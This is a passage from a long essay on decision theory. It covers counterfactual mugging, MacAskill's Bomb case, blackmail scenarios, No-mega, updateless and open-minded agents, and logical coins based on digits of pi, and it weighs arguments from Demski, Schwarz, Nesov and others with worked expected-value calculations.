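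The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Schmied quotes, takes the symmetry more seriously. He isn't sure whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist, or whether we don't exist and someone in a real world is thinking about us. If you share that doubt, you have a reason to care what happens after heads even if you care only about real people.

Even if you believe that the heads branch is real, its gain can justify your loss only if you care about the person in it. Dai has suggested that human values may make this difficult, because they seem to be partly indexical, meaning that they depend on your own place in the world, as words like "I", "here" and "now" do. For example, you want your own toothache to stop, and a complete description of the universe wouldn't tell you whether it had if it left out which person was you.

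UDT cannot represent such wishes, because its utility function, *U*(*E*), assigns a number to a complete course of events without marking where in those events you are. Dai thinks this may explain why UDT's advice looks bizarre to many people. Dai did not entirely intend this assumption, and does not know how to remove it while keeping the advantages of being updateless.

Indexical values are also a problem for the precommitment argument, which assumed that you value the same things after the toss as you would have before it. Suppose you want money for yourself at both times. Before the toss, "yourself" means whichever person you turn out to be, but after tails it means only the person Omega is asking for $100. If a richer version of you exists in some other world, that person's money isn't yours.

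The philosopher David Lewis believed that all possible worlds exist. He held that "actual" is an indexical word, so calling a world actual just means that it is this one. If Lewis was right, someone who cares only about the actual world is partial to her own surroundings, like someone who cares only about her own town. But if this is the only world, she cares about everything that exists. So the more possible worlds a payer believes exist, the more the refuser's concern for only this one looks like ordinary selfishness.

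But selfishness isn't obviously irrational. Dai is unsure whether indexical values can be justified philosophically, and suspects that they are irrelevant or undesirable in AIs. An argument that nobody should have them would give the refuser a reason to change what she wants. Until someone provides one, she can agree with the payer about which branches exist and still keep her $100.

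## When the actual loss is death or disaster

Nesov's payer loses only $100, but the reasoning that supports paying can also recommend accepting far worse losses. The philosopher William MacAskill devised one such case for *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), and many critics of FDT have since relied on it.

### Bomb

Two open boxes, Left and Right, stand in front of you, and you must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and no bomb if she predicted that you would take Left. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, you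 have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

FDT recommends taking Left. To see why, compare two policies for what to do on seeing a bomb, and suppose that burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million. If you would take Left, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, so there is no bomb and you take Left for nothing. If you would take Right, she almost certainly foresaw that too, so there is a bomb and you pay $100. Before the prediction, the two policies are worth

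Left: −$10,000,000 / 10²⁴ = −$10⁻¹⁷

Right: almost exactly −$100

Taking Left is the better policy unless dying is worse than losing about $10²⁶. But once you have seen the bomb, taking Left is worth −$10,000,000 and Right is worth −$100, so CDT and EDT both recommend Right.

MacAskill thinks this refutes FDT, because any plausible theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what situation you are in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you most. You don't need expected utility theory to see this. To the objection that we are never quite certain of anything, he replies that a similar principle would cover near-certainty. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should also refuse to pay Omega after tails.

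In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks payers and refusers equally often, whereas in Bomb, people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. If the predictor were infallible, they would never see one, and Bomb would be like the hitchhiker's problem with a driver who is never wrong. Because the predictor does make errors, though very rarely, someone can follow the best policy and still burn to death.

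### The gambler and the open box

Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, thinks the objection is like complaining that a good gambling strategy sometimes loses. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better than someone who would take Right. Another commenter, Vaniver, compares MacAskill to someone who hears about a plane crash and calls the passengers morons for boarding.

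These comparisons leave out what makes the case disturbing, which is that you can see the bomb and still avoid it by taking Right. The passengers boarded before they knew about the crash, and a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet. Left would be an excellent gamble if the boxes were closed and there were no note, but with the boxes open, taking Left means choosing to burn. Defenders of taking Left need to show that you should act on the odds even when you already know the result and can still avoid it. Anyone who defends paying after tails needs to show the same thing.

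Demski answers that a decision problem should include how people come to face it. He then judges a way of deciding by its average result across everything that could have happened in that process. In Bomb the process includes the prediction, and in Nesov's case it includes the coin toss. If MacAskill had said only that Left kills you and Right costs $100, FDT would recommend Right. This clarifies the defenders' standard, but critics can still ask why someone looking at a bomb should adopt it.

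MacAskill illustrates his own doubts with sandwiches. Your prior was that you preferred avocado to hummus, but you have tasted both and now know that you prefer hummus. He thinks that judging by the prior would have you choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever you turn out to like. That answers the example because, unlike in Bomb, what you get after learning that you prefer hummus doesn't depend on what you would have done had you learned that you prefer avocado.

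The defenders have a stronger argument when they apply Guaranteed Payoffs to other cases. Several commenters point out that the principle forbids paying the driver once you are safe in the city, which many people think you should do. Vaniver adds a bet on a fair coin that is effectively counterfactual mugging with a $1 stake and a $2 prize. Someone who would pay after losing gains 50 cents on average, while someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs never gets the prize, though people who refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging already accept missing out on such gains.

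### What the simulation sees

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated you sees a bomb. If the simulation sees no bomb, it takes Left, as anyone would. The predictor would then have put a bomb in Left only by mistake, and what you do on seeing it had no influence on her prediction. One commenter observes that UDT recommends Right in this version.

If the simulation does see a bomb, you might be the simulation. Another commenter concludes that you almost certainly are, and so should take Left to help the real person. But the probability depends on what you are going to do. Someone who would take Left almost never sees a bomb in reality, so if she sees one, she is almost certainly the simulation. Someone who would take Right sees a bomb both in reality and in the simulation, so she has about an even chance of being real. If she took Left instead, she would risk an even chance of burning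 for an even chance of saving the real person $100. Each has good reason to do what she already expected to do, so the possibility of being simulated doesn't settle whether you should be someone who takes Left or someone who takes Right.

### MacAskill's other objections

MacAskill also objects that FDT would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only your nationality. The predictor does better than chance without running anything like your algorithm, so FDT treats the connection between your choice and the prediction as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. Several commenters accept this result, since taking one box wouldn't change your nationality.

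MacAskill also finds it implausible that a physical process could gradually become more like a predictor until some minute change reversed what you ought to do. Vaniver replies that a tiny change in price can reverse which of two hotels you should book. MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs, and this objection is harder to answer. Suppose a foreign calculator displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. Whether it does the same sums as ours depends on what the sign means there. One reader says it is enough that the two match once you translate the symbols. Demski calls this a big challenge for FDT, but thinks that anyone who explains consciousness by computation faces it as well.

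MacAskill would rather use CDT to evaluate acts and characters separately. Being someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas may have the best effects, even though defecting is the right act each time. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* similarly says that decision theories "are not about what kind of agent you want to be". A reader replied that we should stop using the word "rational" and ask what real effects we want. That is a good reply when you are choosing a character in advance, but if you are already looking at the bomb, the effect you want is presumably to stay alive.

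### Refusing a blackmailer

In blackmail, unlike in counterfactual mugging, the best policy is to refuse to pay. If someone threatens you anyway, following that policy means suffering the disaster. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the agent can stop it. The researcher releases it only when sure that the agent will pay.

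If the agent would pay, it receives the threat and loses $100 million. If it would refuse, the researcher never releases the virus and the agent loses nothing. Once the virus is out, however, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so CDT recommends paying. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should choose a policy of refusing and follow it.

Their figures leave a lot of room for error. Suppose the researcher always threatens agents that would pay, and mistakenly threatens a fraction *e* of those that would refuse. Refusing is the better policy when

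*e* × $150 million < $100 million

so the researcher could threaten almost two thirds of refusers and refusing would still be better. If the researcher threatened everyone, refusing would deter nothing and would cost an extra $50 million each time.

CDT does worse still if the researcher works from an old copy of the agent's code. Suppose the agent can now rewrite itself to refuse. A CDT agent thinks this cannot affect what the old copy would do. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if it is sure the threat is coming anyway, it would pay $49 million to avoid being changed, since it would lose $150 million by refusing instead of $100 million.

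One of MacAskill's readers sees the same structure in nuclear deterrence. Striking back may do a country no good once it has suffered a nuclear attack, but if other countries know it is ready to strike back, that may prevent the attack.

### Schwarz's one-dollar blackmailer

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a case where refusing to pay looks much worse. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably, but not perfectly, and you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz says that of course you should pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He calls FDT's recommendation insane, but admits that neither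 side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz's objection applies to FDT only when the blackmailer almost never threatens people who would refuse to pay. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if he threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million. If he mistakenly threatened one in 100,000, refusing would cost $10 on average, and paying the dollar would be the better policy under FDT.

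Defenders of FDT often reply that its followers do better. Schwarz answers that this depends on what you compare. Among people who are actually being blackmailed, those who pay do far better, but those who refuse do better if you also count how rarely they are blackmailed. An engineer designing an agent would care about the second comparison, but could instead build a follower of CDT with enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in. One defender objected that this changes the problem instead of solving it, like redefining what counts as a win in chess. Schwarz replied that changing what the agent wants was the point. An engineer could also build an agent that pays Omega because it enjoys honouring bargains it never made, but that gives someone who wants only money no reason to pay.

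In one of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have a child. You know a child would make your life miserable, and you believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child. CDT recommends against it, so people who follow CDT live more happily. A defender of FDT proposed comparing only people whose fathers used the same theory as they do. In that comparison, most would-be followers of CDT are never born. This is a fair way to compare theories handed down through a family, but it gives someone who already exists no further reason to have a child and be miserable.

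A LessWrong user called dxu gave a different reply, arguing that Schwarz assumes the person facing the blackmailer is real, when she might be the hypothetical person whose behaviour the blackmailer is considering. If she refuses, on dxu's view, she is very probably hypothetical. Schwarz responded that he is sure he is real, and that there is "nothing I can do that would make me merely hypothetical". Even if dxu is right about blackmail, the reply doesn't apply to Omega, because Omega asks both people who would pay and people who would refuse.

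### When Omega asks for lives

Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* began raising the stakes soon after Nesov published it. One had Omega say that after heads it might have explained how to build a safe artificial general intelligence, but that after tails it wants you to murder fifteen people. In another commenter's more extreme version, Omega would have responded to heads by filling ten regions the size of the observable universe with whatever humanity would want on reflection, but after tails it asks you to destroy the one we live in.

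Yudkowsky replied that raising the stakes in this way doesn't work, because you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met an Omega that offers this choice. One reader thought the same objection applied to any meeting with Omega. Another called it "still a dodge" and asked what you should do if you are sane.

Yudkowsky's doubt is about the predictor. Suppose that a fraction *t* of the people who believe they are hearing such a request really are. For each genuine request after tails there is, on average, one genuine reward after heads. Complying is then a good policy only if

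*t* × reward > cost

When the loss is $100 and the possible gain is $10,000, *t* must be above 1%. Multiplying both sums by a thousand does not change this threshold, so high stakes alone do not defeat the argument. But a person who believes that a superior being wants fifteen people dead is very probably ill, so *t* is likely to be tiny.

If you stipulate that you are sane and Omega is honest, only the doubt about the principle remains. One commenter accepted the conclusion, writing, "I'd murder 15 people, of course." The victims would die for a benefit that nobody receives. You could object that you may gamble with your own money but not with other people's lives. That rule would let you pay Omega $100 and refuse to kill, but it would also let you burn to death in Bomb, where the life you lose is your own.

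Bomb raises both kinds of doubt too. Nobody could have good evidence that a predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. Suppose that before seeing the boxes you thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that she was a fraud who always puts a bomb in Left. The policy of taking Left would then cost one cent on average, still far less than $100. It would remain the better policy until the probability of fraud rose above about one in 100,000. Most real people would surely be at least that suspicious, so they could take Right without giving up the principle.

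If someone less suspicious is going to take Left and sees a bomb, fraud is about a thousand trillion times likelier than an honest mistake. She can work this out, but if she is updateless, she still follows the policy that was best by her prior, so she takes Left and burns to death.

### Paying $100 and refusing to burn

Policy selection doesn't let you both pay Omega and take Right in Bomb, as the cases are stated, though it is natural to want to. The calculation already includes how bad death is. For that to justify taking Right, you would have to value your life at more than $10²⁶, and you would then refuse a one-in-a-million risk of death for anything less than $10²⁰. If anything, taking Left is the safer policy, because someone who would do so almost never burns, while someone who would pay Omega has an even chance of losing money.

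One of MacAskill's readers suspects that we react badly to tiny chances of horrible outcomes. The reader thinks most people would not touch a button that gave them $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The reader suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If you see the fine, taking Left then costs you $900 more than taking Right, which is a mistake according to Guaranteed Payoffs but not a horrifying one. So horror explains some of our reaction to Bomb, but not the disagreement about principle.

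The theories in earlier sections don't support both paying Omega and refusing to burn either. Someone who accepts separability refuses to pay Omega and takes Right. TDT seems to recommend the opposite in both cases, taking Left and burning but keeping the $100 when Omega asks for it, if it treats the bomb as depending on your decision, as it does the million in the transparent boxes.

Uncertainty about the principle does draw the line. A refuser who gives the payer's view a 1 in 50 chance of being right already has some reason to pay Omega. In general, you should follow the policy if your confidence in judging by policies is above

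loss now / (gain in advance + loss now)

The table values death at $10 million and Schwarz's ruin at $1 million, and treats the predictors as practically perfect.

| Act | Gain in advance | Loss now | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Omega | $4,950 | $100 | 2% |
| Refuse Soares and Fallenstein's blackmailer | $100 million | $50 million | 33% |
| Take Left in Bomb | $100 | $9,999,900 | 99.999% |
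| Refuse Schwarz's blackmailer | $1 | $999,999 | 99.9999% |

Someone who was 90% confident in judging by policies would pay Omega, refuse the $100 million demand, pay the $1 and take Right. Most people would probably like to give these answers. But the calculation adds gains judged in advance to losses judged now, and someone who refuses to pay Omega may not accept that. It also doesn't help someone who is certain that policies are the right measure.

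The loyalty to your past self that Schmied suggests might also require you to pay $100 but not to die. Schmied expects it to give the same recommendations in practice as the usual theories, but loyalty normally has limits. You might keep a promise that costs you $100 and break one that would kill you, without deciding that promises don't matter. A good predictor would foresee that your loyalty had this limit, so you would nearly always find a bomb in Left and pay $100 for Right. That is much less than the $4,950 that someone who refuses to pay Omega gives up on average.

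## Which earlier beliefs should count

If you pay Omega because paying was the best policy by the prior, you have to say which prior you mean. The calculation that gives $4,950 uses a prior in which the coin has even odds but you already know that Omega exists, is honest and plays this game. You set aside how the coin landed and keep everything else you have just learned. If you set aside more, the best policy might be to refuse.

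### No-mega

The rival to Omega mentioned earlier is based on No-mega, an opposite predictor that a reader invented in a comment on *Counterfactual Mugging*. In *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, Caspian describes No-mega as being as trustworthy as Omega. It predicts what you would have done if you had never met it and Omega had asked you for $100. It gives you $10,000 only if you would have refused, and it never asks you to do anything.

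Caspian then imagines a magic box. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. Before you open the box, being a payer is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and being a refuser is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if

*p* < 4,950 / 14,950 ≈ 0.33

At *p* = 0.1, being a payer is worth $4,455 and being a refuser is worth $1,000. At *p* = 0.5, being a payer is worth $2,475 and being a refuser is worth $5,000.

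This matters even without a real box. Before you met anyone, you presumably gave tiny probabilities to meeting Omega and to meeting No-mega. Only the ratio of these probabilities affects which policy is better, so the threshold is the same even if each meeting had a one-in-a-trillion chance.

The natural reply is that you have met Omega. As one commenter pointed out, once Omega appears, the chance that it exists is about 1, while the chance that No-mega exists is still almost zero. That settles the matter for someone who updates on what she sees, but she also updates on tails and refuses to pay. An updateless agent can't use the reply so easily. No-mega rewards a willingness to refuse Omega in cases where Omega never appears, and seeing Omega rules those cases out in the same way that seeing tails rules out heads. Another commenter told the payers that if they ignored having seen tails, they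 had to count No-mega.

A defender of paying answered that Omega is much more likely to appear than to appear while No-mega secretly watches. That is true, but No-mega can pay you even if Omega never appears. One participant eventually conceded that they had assumed your response to Omega matters only in worlds where Omega exists.

In one of the better replies for payers, a reader added MetaOmega, who gives you $10,000 exactly when No-mega would have given you nothing. If you are as likely to meet MetaOmega as No-mega, their rewards cancel out and only Omega's game affects whether you should pay, but nothing in the story makes the two meetings equally likely.

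A reply in *Does UDT really get counter factually mugged* says you should pay because muggers are more likely than anti-muggers under a broad prior such as the universal prior, which favours worlds with short descriptions. Each extra bit (binary digit) in a world's description halves that world's weight. One argument that muggers are more likely is that a description of No-mega has to include Omega's game and then add No-mega's response to it. Two extra bits would be enough, since No-mega would then have a quarter of Omega's weight and *p* would be 0.2. One extra bit would make *p* a third, which is very slightly too high. The argument is reasonable, but it is an argument for a particular prior, and someone with a different prior could be just as updateless and refuse.

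In the same discussion, Nesov rejected the question. He argued that a thought experiment tests one feature of a decision theory, so its author may stipulate that nothing else interferes, and that if a broad prior happened to favour anti-muggers, we should change the experiment. Elsewhere he granted that there is no deep reason to set aside the coin's result while keeping your knowledge of Omega, except that doing so produces a problem you can solve. Stipulation is a fair way to test a theory, but someone whom Omega is actually asking for $100 can't use it to rule out other possibilities, since she could then rule out heads in the same way.

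### Worlds you can see you are not in

In 2024 Demski gave another example of the same problem, called Lizard World. Suppose your prior gives even odds to living on Earth and to living on a planet of lizards who reward people for acting on updated beliefs. If you are certain to play Omega's game if you live on Earth, and the lizards pay refusers more than $4,950, refusing is the better policy. An updateless agent on Earth will then refuse Omega because of the lizards' reward, even though she can see that she isn't on their planet.

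A commenter objected that ordinary agents have this problem too. Someone might give a high prior probability to a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski thinks the problem is worse for updateless agents. Someone who updates can at least dismiss a possibility when she sees that it is false, while an updateless agent keeps giving it the same weight. Another reader expected worlds that reward a policy and worlds that punish it to cancel out. Demski admitted overstating the case but doubted that everything would cancel.

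This matters for the whole method because an agent that starts out knowing little needs a broad prior to learn. A broad prior includes many nonsensical hypotheses, and UDT never removes them. When we say that UDT pays Omega, we have usually excluded them ourselves by writing a prior that contains only Omega and a fair coin.

### Paying every week for the same toss

Demski also imagines that Omega comes back. The week after you pay, it asks for another $100 and explains that it is still using the same toss. It will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought you $10,000 every week, as long as it predicted that you would have paid that week if the coin had landed tails.

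In the repeated games described earlier, Omega tossed a new coin each time, so a payer could expect to win eventually. Here one toss applies to every week, so after tails you never win. But judged by the prior, each week's payment is as good a deal as the first. A policy of paying weekly for 50 years loses $260,000 if the coin lands tails and gains $26 million if it lands heads, so its expected value before the toss is $12.87 million. If you can afford the payments and value each dollar equally, UDT recommends making them all.

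Demski suspects that many payers would feel foolish by the hundredth week. But you already knew in the first week that the coin had landed tails, and you have learned nothing about it since. One commenter compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. If so, any good reason to stop in week 100 was already a good reason not to start, and the discomfort may come only from the total amount paid. Demski later agreed that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition.

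Demski uses it to introduce a possible rule. Let *P*ₜ be the beliefs you would have at time *t* if you had updated on everything so far. At time *t*, you choose the policy that is best according to *P*_f(*t*), where *f*(*t*) is an earlier time that grows without limit as *t* does. Suppose you always act on beliefs that are a year old. You pay Omega for the first year if your old beliefs made No-mega unlikely enough. After that, the beliefs you act on include the fact that the coin landed tails, so you stop paying. You have then lost $5,200 instead of $260,000.

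Such an agent would still do well if Omega tossed a new coin every week. After a year, the beliefs she acts on would include Omega's existence but never the latest toss, so she would keep paying and would collect on about half the tosses. She would also have stopped worrying about No-mega. The delay lets her use what she has long known and disregard what she has just learned. But it doesn't help in Nesov's original story, where she learns about Omega and tails together, because her prior would come to include both at the same time.

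Demski raises an objection to any such rule. Before the toss, a person who expected to stop paying after a year would want to change herself so that she kept going, because at even odds each further week is worth $4,950. An updateless agent supposedly has no such wish, but Demski said in 2024 that nobody had proved this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) then proved that an agent that chooses a whole policy by its prior never strictly prefers one that involves modifying itself. The proof assumes that only behaviour affects the results, so for every policy that involves self-modification, another does equally well by producing the same behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. For an agent that chooses its response to each observation separately,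 they need the further assumption that its choices are coordinated.

The theorem removes one of Demski's doubts about UDT but not the one about lizards. It compares policies using the agent's own prior, so an agent with a foolish prior will see just as little reason to change.

Demski also sketches a compromise in which your possible selves bargain. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will make five demands for payment, all based on one coin toss. You choose how many to pay by maximizing the product of what you would have after tails and what you would have after heads, rather than their average. This method comes from bargaining theory.

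| Payments | Money after tails | Money after heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

You pay twice and then refuse. This matches the feeling that you owe something, but not everything, to the person you might have been. Demski points out that the self who gets tails gains nothing from the deal, so she has no reason to bargain unless it is part of some larger exchange. The rule also makes how often you pay depend on your savings. Someone who owned exactly $100 would refuse even a single demand, since paying would reduce the product to zero.

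### Possibilities you had not thought of

A prior can also be poor because something never occurred to you. If you have never thought of No-mega, your prior gives it no probability, and paying may look better than it should. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked what an updateless agent should do when it first thinks of such a possibility. They had in mind AI systems that might commit themselves early, before they had thought of many possibilities.

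When a closed-minded agent thinks of a new possibility, she keeps to the policy she has already chosen. An open-minded agent asks what probability she should have given that possibility at the outset, if she had thought of it then, and switches to the policy that is best by this revised prior. Suppose you have decided to pay Omega and then think of No-mega. You refuse if you conclude that you should have considered the two equally likely, but you pay if you conclude that you should have given Omega a 90% chance and No-mega 10%. Either way, you don't use the fact that it was Omega who came, or that the coin landed tails.

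Macé and colleagues illustrate the difference between this and updating with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The other driver acts first but can predict Alice perfectly. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is never to swerve, a normal driver foresees this and swerves, but a crazy driver, who never swerves, hits her. If her policy is to swerve when the other driver doesn't, a normal driver foresees this and keeps going, so she gets −1 against either driver. If the other driver is crazy with probability *c*, never swerving has an expected payoff of −10*c*, so it is the better policy when *c* is below 0.1.

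Suppose Alice has never considered that a driver might be crazy. She adopts the policy of never swerving, and the other car keeps coming. If she is closed-minded, she crashes. If she updates, she swerves whatever *c* was. If she is open-minded, she swerves only if she thinks *c* should have been above 0.1. Being open-minded lets her account for a possibility she overlooked, but it doesn't protect her from bad luck. If she settles on 0.05, she still crashes, much like the person who sees the bomb and takes Left.

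It also allows others to manipulate her. A normal driver might keep going on purpose, knowing that this will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general both rule out such manipulation and always follow the policy that is best by her revised prior. They prefer following that policy.

Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier described how agents might race to commit themselves first. In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, he argued that this problem comes back, because agents would now compete to behave strangely to change each other's priors. The reply was that others could gain only by making you aware of something you would have wanted to know about at the outset. That is a good answer if you can judge how likely the new possibility should have seemed. Otherwise, someone could get you to refuse Omega just by telling you about No-mega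 and convincing you that its probability should have been a third.

Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness about logical facts, doubted in the same thread that anyone knows how to set such priors. Reverse Bayesianism, a rule that Macé and colleagues discuss, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities you already had in mind. It doesn't set the probability of the new one, which is the number you need in No-mega's case. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle new possibilities without changes. If thinking of No-mega only divides up something your prior already covered, such as "some other being appears", you may not need a new prior, but you still have to decide how much of that probability No-mega gets.

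Nothing new occurs to you in Demski's weekly case, so this kind of open-mindedness doesn't stop the payments. Demski extends open-mindedness to people who are still finding out which prior they ought to have. Suppose we were building an AI that never updated, and had narrowed the right prior down to two candidates, one of them disastrous. We would want the AI to find out which was right, not to act forever on a mixture of the two. People are in a similar position with their own priors. One commenter replied that this is still updating. Someone could punish you for revising your prior, just as Omega would have withheld $10,000 from someone who let the coin's result change her mind.

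### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In September 2009, Nesov published a version of the case with a logical coin, in which an even digit of pi replaces tails and an odd digit replaces heads. Omega says it has just found out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Since 8 is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, it would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on an even digit.

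If you don't know the digit, even odds are reasonable, and paying is again worth $4,950 by the prior. You can describe a coin landing heads without contradicting yourself, even if it landed tails, but the 10,000th digit of pi could not have been anything but 8. The branch in which the digit is odd, which replaces the heads branch, is therefore impossible in the same way as one in which 2 + 2 = 5.

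Nesov meant the case to undermine the intuition that a coin "could" have gone either way and a digit could not. In both cases, you gave the alternatives even odds only because you didn't know which was true. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a LessWrong post from March 2012, made a similar point: if a safe contains a fact about the world, and you can open it as soon as you solve a mathematical problem, your ignorance of what is in the safe feels just like your ignorance of the solution.

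Other commenters thought there was a difference. UDT starts from a fixed collection of possible worlds and uses observations only to find out which of them you are in. A mathematical discovery can show that one of those worlds was never possible, so it changes the collection. The commenter who argued this tentatively concluded that you shouldn't pay.

Omega's prediction is also a problem if you can calculate the digit yourself. Suppose the digit is odd. Omega then has to work out what you would do if it were even. If you believe whatever Omega tells you, it only has to predict how you would respond to the words "the digit is even". But if you calculate the digit, you will find that it is odd, even in Omega's simulation, so it is unclear what it would mean for you to have checked the digit and found it even.

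Nesov's answer is that Omega performs surgery on your reasoning. It finds the step that works out the digit, replaces "odd" with "even" and sees what you do next. Whether it does this makes a large difference to someone who always checks the digit before answering. These are the values of two policies by the even odds she starts with:

| Policy | Omega leaves her arithmetic alone | Omega alters the result |
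|---|---|---|
| Pay whatever she finds | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay unless she finds that the digit is even | $5,000 | $0 |

If Omega leaves her arithmetic alone, the second policy wins the reward without costing her anything. When the digit is odd, her simulated self notices that Omega's claim is false, realises the situation is imaginary and agrees to pay. When the digit is even, she discovers this and keeps her $100. If Omega alters the result, her simulated self finds an even digit and refuses, so she gets no reward.

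Surgery is hard to define, however. A commenter asked Nesov how Omega would work out what you would do if 0 were odd, since so much of your thinking depends on 0 being even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* makes the same point about pi. A sophisticated reasoner may calculate a digit of pi by many methods, some encrypted and some with error checking. To make them all agree on a false digit, Omega would have to falsify the rest of mathematics too. If Omega alters only the calculations it can find, two agents who behave identically may receive different rewards because one does her arithmetic where Omega can't find it. This would make the problem unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard.

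The post from 2012 considers a more general way to define the prediction. If the digit is odd, "if it is even, she pays" and "if it is even, she refuses" both start from a false assumption, so both can be proved. A commenter suggested that Omega should believe the statement with the shorter proof. This works if the agent's decision procedure is simple and the digit is hard to calculate. But if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, both statements have short proofs that don't depend on the agent, and comparing their lengths doesn't show what she would do. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from 2013, tries scoring mathematical theories by how many consistency conditions they meet, so that false statements can have a degree of plausibility. This approach also has trouble when Omega has to say what the agent would have done if a digit had been different. *Two Major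 Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* also lists the lack of updatelessness about computations as a basic obstacle for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time.

One possible solution is to choose at random which digit Omega asks about. Nesov notes that the 10,000th digit is 8 and the 10,001st is 5. If Omega tosses a coin to decide between them, the heads branch is one in which it asks about the 5, which is possible. This also addresses a commenter's worry that Omega might know the digit beforehand and choose it in order to collect. But the problem then depends on an ordinary coin rather than a logical one.

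With a logical coin, you also have to decide how far back to look for the beliefs that count, since you once didn't know that 2 + 2 = 4. The question in the 2012 post is whether an agent that accepted a bargain about a digit should still honour it once the digit is as obvious as that sum. An agent that never wants to regret what its later self does seems to need a fixed prior over mathematics that keeps giving weight to impossible worlds after the agent has learned they are impossible. Even people who would pay on an ordinary coin toss may find this hard to accept.

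### What you lose by ignoring what you know

Soto concludes from cases like these that letting your actions depend on a fact helps you wherever the fact matters, but you can also lose the benefit of having committed to ignore it. If Omega may one day offer you its game about the trillionth digit of pi, you have a reason not to let that digit influence you. But a quiz host may also ask you about it, and then you would want to know. If these were the only two occasions, you could use the digit for the quiz and ignore it with Omega. The conflict arises because you can't foresee every occasion when using the digit might help or hurt you.

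Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid learning, since its policy already settles how it will use what it learns. Soto agreed. The difficulty is deciding beforehand which facts your actions may depend on, and different priors give different answers. You can't avoid this by learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to ignore, because either what you learned influences that decision or you are still deciding from the prior.

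*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a partial rule, which is to use any information that Omega would hold fixed when it imagines the other result. Suppose a gauge predicts the toss with 99.9% accuracy, and its reading would stay the same in Omega's prediction. If it points to tails, you should refuse to pay, because a 0.1% chance of $10,000 is worth only $10. If it points to heads, you should be willing to pay. Before you look at the gauge, this policy has an expected value of about $4,995, compared with $4,950 for always paying. But the rule assumes that no one rewards you for what you would have done if the gauge, or anything else you rely on, had been different. No-mega breaks this assumption by rewarding you for how you would have treated Omega.

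Soto represents commitments as sets of facts to ignore. With *n* facts, there are 2ⁿ possible commitments, ranging from ignoring nothing to ignoring everything. Nesov's case, with No-mega added, has two important facts, and the four ways of treating them give these answers:

| Facts you act on | Answer to Omega |
|---|---|
| Omega came, and the coin landed tails | Refuse |
| Omega came | Pay |
| The coin landed tails | Refuse |
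| Neither | Pay if No-mega's chance was below 0.33 |

The usual argument for paying belongs in the second row, and the refuser's belongs in the first.

A commenter on Soto's argument proposed ignoring observations but acting on anything you have worked out by thinking. You would then pay when Omega tosses a real coin, and refuse when it uses a digit of pi that you have calculated. The commenter was willing to lose money in the logical version so that you would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that one can always separate observation from calculation, and thought that other agents might still profit from ignoring what they had worked out. The rule also doesn't change the No-mega case. You know that Omega came because you saw it, so if you ignore all your observations, you should still pay only if No-mega's chance was below 0.33.
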